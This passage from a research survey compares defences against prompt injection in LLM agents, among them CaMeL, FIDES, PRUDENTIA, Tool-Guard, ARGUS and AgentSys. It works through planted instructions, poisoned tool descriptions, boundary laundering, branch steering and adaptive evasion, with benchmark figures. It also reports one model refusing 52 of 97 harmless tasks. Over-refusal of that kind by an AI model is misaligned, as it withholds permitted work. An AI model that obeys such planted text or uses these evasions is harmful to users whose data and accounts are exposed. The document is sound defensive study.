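This property, called control-flow integrity, means that the agent can follow only paths already in its plan, and that only trusted information determines the plan. It doesn't protect the values that pass along those paths, so CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, records where each value came from and applies a policy before each tool call.

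| | ACE | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| What the planner reads | The request and an optional trusted note | The request and the tool descriptions |
| When the system checks information flows | Before the run, over the whole plan | During the run, before each tool call |
| What outside text can't do | Add a step to the plan | Add a step to the plan |
| What outside text can still do | Supply false values and influence branches | The same, unless a policy blocks the resulting call |
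| What the design takes for granted | The request, the note and the clearances | The request, the tool descriptions and the policies |

Both designs also depend on correct software. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work showing that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect leaks, like the one through `b`. If the secret doesn't start with a zero, the line inside the branch never runs, so the interpreter may leave the label on `b` unchanged. ACE's static checker examines that line before the program runs, so it can reveal a flow that watching one run would miss.

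### What CaMeL costs, and how agents can undo it

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, credit CaMeL with near-zero attack success and high task completion on AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with newer models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. An orchestrator takes the user's request and gives parts of it to agents that specialise in, for example, email or calendars. Each configuration faced 949 attacks and 97 tasks without attacks:

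| Model | Attacks that worked: no CaMeL | Attacks that worked: CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | Tasks completed: CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

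Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. On the other 45, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%. Stronger models' completion rates generally fall less, probably because they write better programs. These models also have less to gain from CaMeL on this benchmark. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding it lowered the completion rate without preventing any attacks. But the attacks were a fixed set, and a stronger attacker might have succeeded. Unlike a model's own resistance, CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is.

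The attacks that still worked exploited the handover between agents. In a demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both follow their plans. But the orchestrator puts the summary into the sentence it sends to the notification agent, which treats the whole sentence as its user's request. That agent's planner reads the planted instruction and adds an email to its plan.

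Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and the receiving planner sees only the instructions. It stopped every attack in the benchmark, but the completion rate fell further, to 66.0% with GPT-5.5 and 24.7% with GPT-4.1. The tests ran without data policies, so they measured how well multi-CaMeL protects the steps, but not how well it protects the values.

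### Poisoned tool descriptions

CaMeL's planner trusts tool descriptions, and an outside supplier may have written them. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi et al.) studies what happens when one tool's description changes how an agent uses another. In its example, a user asks to transfer $5,000 between two accounts. The description of a backup tool says the agent must email the account details to an outside address before any transfer. The agent adds the email to its plan and never calls the backup tool.

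ACE's abstract planner never reads such descriptions. Shi and colleagues' defence, Tool-Guard, keeps them but uses isolated planning, which means showing the planner only some of the descriptions at a time:

1. Tool-Guard keeps two lists of tools. At first, every tool is on the main list.
2. At each step, the planner chooses an action from each list without seeing the descriptions on the other. It can also reply that no tool is suitable.
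3. A model checks the proposed call. It asks whether the call fits the user's request and the steps so far, and whether the inputs come from the request or earlier results.
4. If the call fails, Tool-Guard moves that tool to the second list and the agent plans again.

In the transfer example, the email tool moves to the second list, where the backup tool's description can't influence its use. The agent can still use the email tool if the user actually wants to send an email.

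The researchers poisoned about 40% of AgentDojo's tools. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack worked in 10 of 97 tasks without a defence and in none with Tool-Guard. When an attacker repeatedly rewrote the tool descriptions to get past the defence, 15 attacks worked without Tool-Guard and 2 with it. Tasks took about 3.7 times as long with Tool-Guard.

In a further test with GPT-4o, removing the second list didn't change the share of attacks that got through, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 72.2% to 55.7%. The checks therefore blocked attacks, while the second list let the agent continue its work afterwards. Those checks depend on a model's judgement, and the agent still chooses each step after reading the previous result. Tool-Guard reduces the influence of tool descriptions, but it doesn't produce a plan that anyone could approve before the run.

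### The argument over replanning

Xiang and colleagues object that fixed plans fail even when nobody is attacking. In one of their examples, a user asks for last week's sales from a billing service, and the plan requests them from a web address that the service has replaced. A useful agent would read the new documentation and change its request, but a fixed plan only lets the agent repeat the request that failed. A failing software test causes more trouble, because nobody can plan the repairs before seeing each failure.

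Li, Wen and colleagues count only six tasks that need replanning among AgentDojo's 97. In a more typical task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a named file, so the agent can plan in advance to read the file and send the money. A system that failed all six replanning tasks could still complete the other 91, or 93.8%, so AgentDojo makes fixed plans look more capable than they are.

Li, Wen and colleagues therefore built AgentDyn, whose 60 tasks all need replanning. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each also includes a useful instruction in outside text, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. CaMeL's completion rate fell sharply on AgentDyn.

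AgentDyn includes only tasks that fixed plans handle badly, so its results don't show how often such plans would fail in ordinary use. But the count of six understates the problem. In the multi-agent test, GPT-5.5 completed 13 fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most failures to committing to a plan before seeing the data. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, some plans queried one machine's records, received those of a similar machine, and kept running. An agent that read the reply might have noticed the mistake.

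Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that attacks on agents succeed much more often when the user lets a document's contents determine the action instead of naming one. These requests also give a planner the least information. A fixed plan can avoid the danger by not letting the document determine the action, but then it doesn't do what the user asked.

### Who chooses the branch?

A planner can prepare for surprises by writing branches. For the withdrawn address, the plan could include a branch where the agent looks up the new address if the request fails. Xiang and colleagues accept that branches help with a few expected faults, but argue that nobody can list every fault in advance.

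*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a fixed plan can handle by branching. It adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where almost anything might appear. The planner, which never sees the screen, writes a program that repeatedly queries the reader about what is there, checks the answer against an expected situation, and then acts. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches in CaMeL's AgentDojo plans. In a typical run, about half of the plan went unused.

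The test used 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without isolation. With a fixed plan, it completed 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) at least once in five attempts. The second figure applies only if something can recognise the successful attempt. These results are much better than many would expect from a planner that can't see the screen, but the agent still failed almost three-quarters of the tasks on its first attempt.

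Attackers can also exploit a plan's branches. In branch steering, they use false information to lead the agent down a path already in its plan. Most web-browsing plans, for example, include a step that finds and closes cookie pop-ups. Foerster and colleagues put a fake pop-up inside an advertisement, and the reader reported it as genuine. The program then clicked on it, which opened the attacker's site. Every action was in the approved plan, so the attack did not violate control-flow integrity.

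The researchers tried checking the reader's answers against the page's code and against a second model. The code check caught the fake pop-up in one type of advertisement but missed it in another. The second model struggled to reject fake pop-ups without also blocking legitimate clicks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes another defence, COBRA, and a benchmark that switches each part of a defence on and off to show which attacks that part stops.

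False values can do harm even in a plan with no branches. For example, CaMeL's payment rule fixes who receives the money for Joe's flowers but lets a web page inflate the amount. Developers can write policies to limit such values if they know which values are reasonable. For computer use, they would also need to know what each click does, since the same click can close a window or confirm a purchase.

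### The billing repair under a fixed plan

Suppose the operations agent's planner has written this program for ticket 4127, before anyone opens the ticket. `reader` is a model without tools:

```
ticket = read_ticket(4127)
log    = read_log(ticket.job)

if reader(log, "Did the export time out?"):
    page    = search_wiki("billing export timeout")
    seconds = reader(page, "Recommended limit, as a whole number")
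    edit_config(ticket.job, time_limit = seconds)
    send_message("on-call engineer", "Limit changed, please rerun")

else if reader(log, "Has a password expired?"):
    secret  = read_secret("billing-database")
    edit_config(ticket.job, password_version = secret.version)
    send_message("on-call engineer", "Version changed, please rerun")

else:
    send_message("on-call engineer", "Cause not recognised")
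```

A static analyser can establish a lot about this plan. The plan allows three sequences of tool calls, while the original loop allows 7,776 (6^5) sequences of five calls alone. Its messages have fixed wording and a fixed recipient, so no run can put a password in a message. It reads the credential store only in the password branch and passes what it reads there only to `edit_config`.

| What the agent encounters | What happens |
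|---|---|
| An honest timeout or expired password | The agent makes the repair |
| A log line asking for the password in a message | The message stays the same |
| A wiki page that says the timeout repair needs a password | The agent doesn't fetch one, because the timeout branch has no such step |
| A wiki page that adds a new export server | The server stays the same, because the plan takes only a number from the page |
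| A wiki page that recommends a limit of one second | The agent sets that limit, and the export fails again |
| A ticket that names the wrong job | The agent may change that job's settings |
| A customer's name that makes the reader report an expired password | The agent opens the credential store unnecessarily |
| A fault in `currency-rates` | The agent reports that it doesn't recognise the cause |

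The plan stops the attacks that add a password step or a new destination, however convincing the planted text is. Developers could prevent the one-second limit by requiring the number to be between 300 and 3,600. The false report of an expired password is harder to prevent because the reader has to interpret the log. The attacker can make the agent open the credential store but can't get the password into a message.

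These guarantees depend on keeping memory away from the planner. If the planner could read in the false note from March that every billing repair starts with the password, it might put `read_secret` at the top of the program. An information-flow check would accept that step, because reading a secret without sending it anywhere doesn't break any rule.

The program also relies on hindsight, because it has branches for exactly the two faults in the earlier runs. A planner with only the engineer's request and the tool descriptions would have to guess what might be wrong. When `currency-rates` is the cause, the agent stops and the engineer has to read the log. The engineer can then ask the agent to extend the time limit for `currency-rates`, and the planner can write a new program for that request. But by then the engineer has diagnosed the fault, and a planted line in the log could mislead the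 engineer too.

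## How well can a plan be checked while it changes?

With a fixed plan, the engineer has to diagnose every fault that the planner didn't expect. Alternatively, the operations agent can replan as it reads, and each action is checked just before it happens. The same call can be right in one task and wrong in another, so the check has to depend on which texts led the agent to propose the call.

### Labels that follow the data

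ACE attaches labels to data in order to check a whole plan before it runs. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how to do this while an agent is working and its plan is still open. Each message in the context gets two labels. The trust label is "untrusted" if an outsider could have written the message. The secrecy label lists the people who may read it. When the agent derives something new, `z`, from two messages `x` and `y`, the labels combine:

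```
trust(z)   = trusted if x and y are both trusted, otherwise untrusted
readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

`∩` keeps only the people on both lists. If all staff may read the ticket but only Ana and Ben may read the billing password, only Ana and Ben may read a message based on both.

Nobody can say exactly which parts of a context influenced a model's reply, so the system gives the reply the combined labels of the whole context. Static analysis also has to assume that any text in the context may have influenced the reply, but it must account for every text the agent might ever read, while the system accounts only for those the agent has read in this run.

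Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the call against the developers' rules. A typical trust rule allows an action with serious consequences only if the context is trusted. A typical secrecy rule lets a tool send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

Suppose the developers label the request, the ticket and the log as trusted, but not the wiki, because many employees can edit it. They apply the trust rule to `read_secret` and `edit_config`, and the secrecy rule to `send_message`. The agent then meets the doctored page that lists a password as part of the timeout repair:

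| Call | Context before the call | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Trusted | Runs |
| `read_log` | Trusted | Runs |
| `search_wiki` | Trusted | Runs and returns the doctored page |
| `read_secret` | Untrusted | Blocked |

Any wiki page makes the context untrusted, along with everything the agent derives from it, so the check stops the call without having to recognise the page as an attack. The secrecy rule also stops the earlier attack, in which a planted log line made the agent send the password to an attacker. The attacker isn't one of the password's permitted readers, so the rule blocks the message even if the developers wrongly trusted the log.

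### How labels spread

The trust rule also stops both clean runs. In the password run, the agent learns from the wiki that it should look in the credential store, so the check blocks `read_secret`. In the timeout run, the check blocks `edit_config` because the 900-second limit comes from the wiki. The log contains names that customers typed, so the developers should label it untrusted too. If they do, the agent can't change any settings after its second step.

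Costa and colleagues measured how much labels and checks reduce task completion, using GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Without them, an ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the benchmark's four areas, and 152 attacks succeeded. With them, no attacks succeeded, but the average completion rate fell to 42%. The rate fell most for Slack tasks, from 93.3% to 20.0%. It hardly fell for travel tasks, because many of their tools only had to satisfy the secrecy rule.

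FIDES slows the spread of labels by keeping untrusted text in variables and having a separate model without tools read it, as CaMeL does. But FIDES hides only text that would make the context untrusted, and its planner can also open a variable and change its plan. Once the planner opens a variable, the context stays untrusted for the rest of the run.

As in the fixed billing plan, the separate model could read the wiki page and extract the time limit for `edit_config`. The developers would still have to let `edit_config` accept an untrusted number.

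FIDES with checks also stopped every attack and completed an average of 50% of tasks, eight percentage points more than the ordinary agent with checks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage was 16 points. Hiding the text wasn't enough by itself, since 21 attacks succeeded when the researchers turned the checks off. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trust rule forbids.

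The perfect security score also depends on good labels. The researchers labeled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it, but a company has to decide which fields to distrust before it knows where an attacker will write.

Costa and colleagues suggest relaxing the trust rule for very short answers. A yes or no can hardly carry a hidden command, so a policy might let the agent act on one even if it comes from untrusted text. But a single yes is enough for the doctored page to misdirect the agent. If the planner asks whether the repair needs a password, the page's text produces a yes, and the agent opens the credential store.

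The labels also miss the indirect leaks that ACE's static checker looks for. If the agent contacts a supplier only when a secret figure is high, the contact reveals that the figure is high. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because preventing them would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action once the agent has read a secret.

### Planning around the checks

The planner in FIDES isn't given the rules, so it sometimes triggers blocks it could have avoided. In one Slack task, it fetched a list of channels even though the request named the right channel, and the list made the context untrusted.

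Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), including several of the Microsoft researchers behind FIDES, tried giving the planner this information in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, is given each tool's rule and the current label of its own context. Before it opens a variable, it must explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

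PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a text, or declare it trusted. For example, if an email lists ten jobs that each require a consequential action, the user can endorse the email and the agent can do all ten after one interruption. If the agent opens the email without endorsement, the user has to approve ten separate calls. When the agent only has to show the user something from an email, it can open the email without asking.

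The researchers counted how often each agent would need a person's approval on AgentDojo. With GPT-5, the averages over five runs were:

| Agent | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels, asking only when a check fails | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
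| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| PRUDENTIA | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needed far less supervision and completed slightly more tasks. But it depends on a model that can plan around the rules. With GPT-4o, it completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. It also cost 4 to 6 cents per task with that model, while the ordinary agent with labels cost about 1 cent or less.

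PRUDENTIA did even better on WASP, a set of browser tasks on simulated websites. It blocked every attack and never needed approval. But the users in that test only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent had no reason to open untrusted text.

Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals without real participants, by assuming that a person would approve the calls in successful runs and stop any that came from an attack. In practice, endorsement reduces the number of decisions but makes each one more important. If the engineer skims the doctored wiki page and endorses it, the trust rule no longer stops anything the page leads to, including `read_secret`. If asked to approve that one call instead, the engineer would at least see the credential store mentioned.

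### Influence without copied text

Labelling the whole context can't show which text caused an action. Conventional taint tracking tries to identify that text, but Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ghost in the Agent* that it misses influence that passes through a language model. The model may reword a text so thoroughly that none of the original phrases remain. It may also store the text in memory and use it days later, when the original labels are gone.

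Text can determine which tool an agent calls without appearing in the call. In one example, an agent normally passes its search results to a tool that runs code. A poisoned result contains a claim that a compliance rule requires all results to go to an outside server first, so the agent sends them there. The doctored wiki page has the same kind of influence, because the call to `read_secret` need not contain any of the page's text.

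The NeuroTaint system examines the log of a finished run. It builds a graph of where each text came from and saves this information with anything the agent stores in memory. For each sensitive call, it searches the inputs for traces of outside text, first by wording and then by meaning. If it finds none, it replaces the outside text with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and uses a model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call.

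In the wiki attack, removing the page would probably remove the call to `read_secret`, so NeuroTaint could trace the call to the page. But it would also trace the use of the credential store in the password run to a legitimate page. The test detects influence, but someone still has to judge whether that influence was harmful.

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, which has 200 scenarios where outside text influences a sensitive call and 200 where it doesn't. NeuroTaint detected the influence in 187 of the first 200 and raised 16 false alarms. The researchers' version of FIDES detected it in 108 and raised 106 false alarms.

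The comparison probably makes FIDES look worse than it is. Cai and colleagues treat it as a detector of known paths between tools, but in the original design, every reply inherits the trust label of the whole context. If the agent had read the false compliance rule, its context would have been labeled untrusted, and the trust rule could have blocked the call. Their version also raised no alarms in four of the 20 agent frameworks, possibly because of how they connected it. On InjecAgent, the two systems scored almost the same. The stronger criticism of FIDES is that it can't distinguish text that influenced an action from text that was merely present.

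NeuroTaint reports problems only after the agent has acted. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar test during the task. After a tool returns outside text, it repeats the agent's next decision with the original text and with a cleaned version, without carrying out either action. If the proposed action depends on the suspicious text, AgentSentry removes the instructions from that text and lets the agent continue.

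No attack succeeded in the AgentDojo tests, and agents still completed an average of 76.1% of users' tasks under attack. But the cleaning step keeps information that seems relevant to the task, so a false statement about what a repair requires might survive it.

### When the right action depends on what the agent reads

Most AgentDojo requests specify the action, so an unrelated action is easier to spot. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder benchmark, AgentLure, in which the agent has to find the details in documents. For example, a user asks the agent to pay the latest electricity bill, and only the bill gives the amount and the account. An attacker adds a note to the bill asking for the same amount to go to another account as a "service charge". The benchmark combines 40 such tasks with eight types of attack, for 320 tests.

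The researchers' defence, ARGUS, uses language models to divide each text into passages and label each one normal or anomalous. A passage is anomalous if it conflicts with the task or contains a claim that earlier evidence doesn't support. Before the agent takes an action that changes something, ARGUS traces the action's inputs back to these passages. It allows the action only if the normal passages are enough to justify it and the action stays within the user's request. Otherwise, it blocks the action and gives the agent a hint for another attempt.

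The tests compared ARGUS with eight other defences, including ACE and MELON, which reruns the agent without the user's request to see whether outside text is driving its actions. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model:

| Defence | Attacks that worked | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% |
| ACE | 11.6% | 80.0% | 35.3% |
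| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% |

ARGUS has the best balance of security and usefulness here, and the agent completed only two fewer of the 40 harmless tasks with it than without it. But ARGUS is much better at stopping the attacker than at getting the user's work done. Under attack, the agent completed only about a third of users' tasks, slightly fewer than with no defence.

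ARGUS might also miss the wiki attack because it doesn't check actions that only read. It would let `read_secret` run unless the developers classified reading a password as a consequential action. It would check the later call to `edit_config`, but by then the password would be in the agent's context.

### Giving each subtask its own context

AgentSys, by Wen and colleagues, keeps raw tool results away from the main agent. Before each tool call, the main agent specifies what information it wants back. A temporary worker agent with a fresh context reads the result and returns that information, and AgentSys then discards the worker's context. The main agent can still change its plan after each answer.

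The protection depends on what the main agent requests. For the wiki search, it might ask for this:

```
{"time_limit": number}
```

The false claim about a password can't fit in that answer. If the main agent asks for `{"repair_steps": text}` instead, the claim can come back as one of the steps.

Isolation also reduces the number of steps that planted text can influence. An ordinary agent rereads its earlier results at every step. In Wen and colleagues' tests of undefended agents on tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when they entered with the first result and 5.9% of the time when they entered with the third.

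On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, isolation alone reduced the attack success rate from 30.7% to 2.2%. The full system, which also checks some of the workers' actions and cleans suspicious text, reduced the rate to 0.8%. It completed 64.4% of harmless tasks, slightly more than the 63.5% without a defence, perhaps because the model works better with a shorter context. AgentDojo suits this design because most of its tasks make clear what information the agent needs. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the answer in advance is harder in exploratory work, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar fault.

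The boundary is also less strict than it appears, because the code checks that the worker's answer is in a valid data format but not that it contains only the requested fields. Attackers can exploit this by telling the worker to add a field, which raised their success rate to 1.4%. Attacks that a program repeatedly refined succeeded 2.1% of the time overall and 6.9% of the time in banking.

### A second model as judge

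Several of these systems use a second model to judge what the agent proposes. The judge can consider meaning, which rules and labels can't, but it is also vulnerable to planted text. Xiang and colleagues would therefore never show it raw text from outside. The judge would see only a structured description of a proposed change to the plan, and answer one narrow question about it. For the wiki attack, the description might look like this:

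```
request:   find out why the billing report failed and fix it
fault:     export timeout
plan:      edit_config(time_limit), send_message
proposed:  add read_secret("billing-database") before edit_config
source:    wiki page
```

A good judge model could reject a change that requires a password after an export timeout, because the timeout doesn't explain the need for one. It could approve the same change if the fault were "password expired". The trust rule blocks the change in both cases, so adding the judge could allow a useful repair that the rule would prevent. But the description of the fault comes from the log, so an attacker who gets a false error message into the log could make the new step look reasonable without addressing the judge.

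AgentSys follows this principle in part. Its judge receives the user's request and a list of tool calls, but no raw results. It checks only workers' calls that could change something, so it wouldn't examine a call to `read_secret`. The models in ARGUS read outside text, so an attacker could influence them directly.

Xiang and colleagues also suggest having a model write a small program to check a result before the agent relies on it. If a user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program could accept only a number from the correct cell of the table and ignore the surrounding text. This would keep out a planted instruction, but not a false number in the right cell.

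A model judge seems to work better when other software has already found what it needs to examine. Cai and colleagues had models judge the 203 cases that NeuroTaint flagged. Claude Opus 4.6 confirmed 179 of the 187 real ones and none of the 16 false alarms, while the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini confirmed only 126 of the real ones. The researchers had written the scenarios beforehand, so nobody was adapting an attack to fool the judges.

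Real attackers adapt to a defence by studying what it blocks and rewriting the planted text, so tests with fixed attacks overstate how much protection it gives. Weng and colleagues tested this by giving the people who wrote AgentLure's attacks full details of ARGUS and the reasons it had blocked each attempt. The attacks' overall success rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, but for attacks hidden in messages between agents it rose from 2.5% to 15%. Each writer submitted one final version of each attack, so someone who kept trying might do better. An attacker can't change a trust label by rewording the text, but can look for a source that the developers labelled wrongly.

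### When a person has to decide

Xiang and colleagues argue that, however good the model is, a person must make some decisions because the request is ambiguous. If a user asks for a summary of "urgent" emails, only the user knows whether that means emails with a deadline today or emails with a certain label. In another example, a developer asks an agent to investigate a bug report that includes a command for reproducing the bug. The command is relevant to the task but could run an attacker's code. The developer or the company must decide whether the agent may run code from strangers.

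When a useful action breaks a rule, as `read_secret` does in the honest password run, a person also has to decide whether to allow it. In PRUDENTIA, the labels determine when a call needs approval, so planted text can't persuade the agent to skip asking. Attackers may still influence what the person reads before answering. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing the person where the information came from and whether it is trusted.

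A request from the operations agent such as "A credential is needed to finish the repair. Allow?" gives the engineer little reason to refuse. A better request would state that the log shows an export timeout and that the agent's only reason to read the password is a wiki page somebody edited yesterday. The engineer might then notice that the timeout doesn't explain why the agent needs a password.

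Even a clear request loses its value if it appears too often. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people get used to security prompts and approve them without thinking. Interrupting people less often is therefore part of the defence. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking some questions at the start of a task, so the agent could ask then whether it may use the credential store for ticket 4127. But at that point the engineer doesn't know whether the password has expired.
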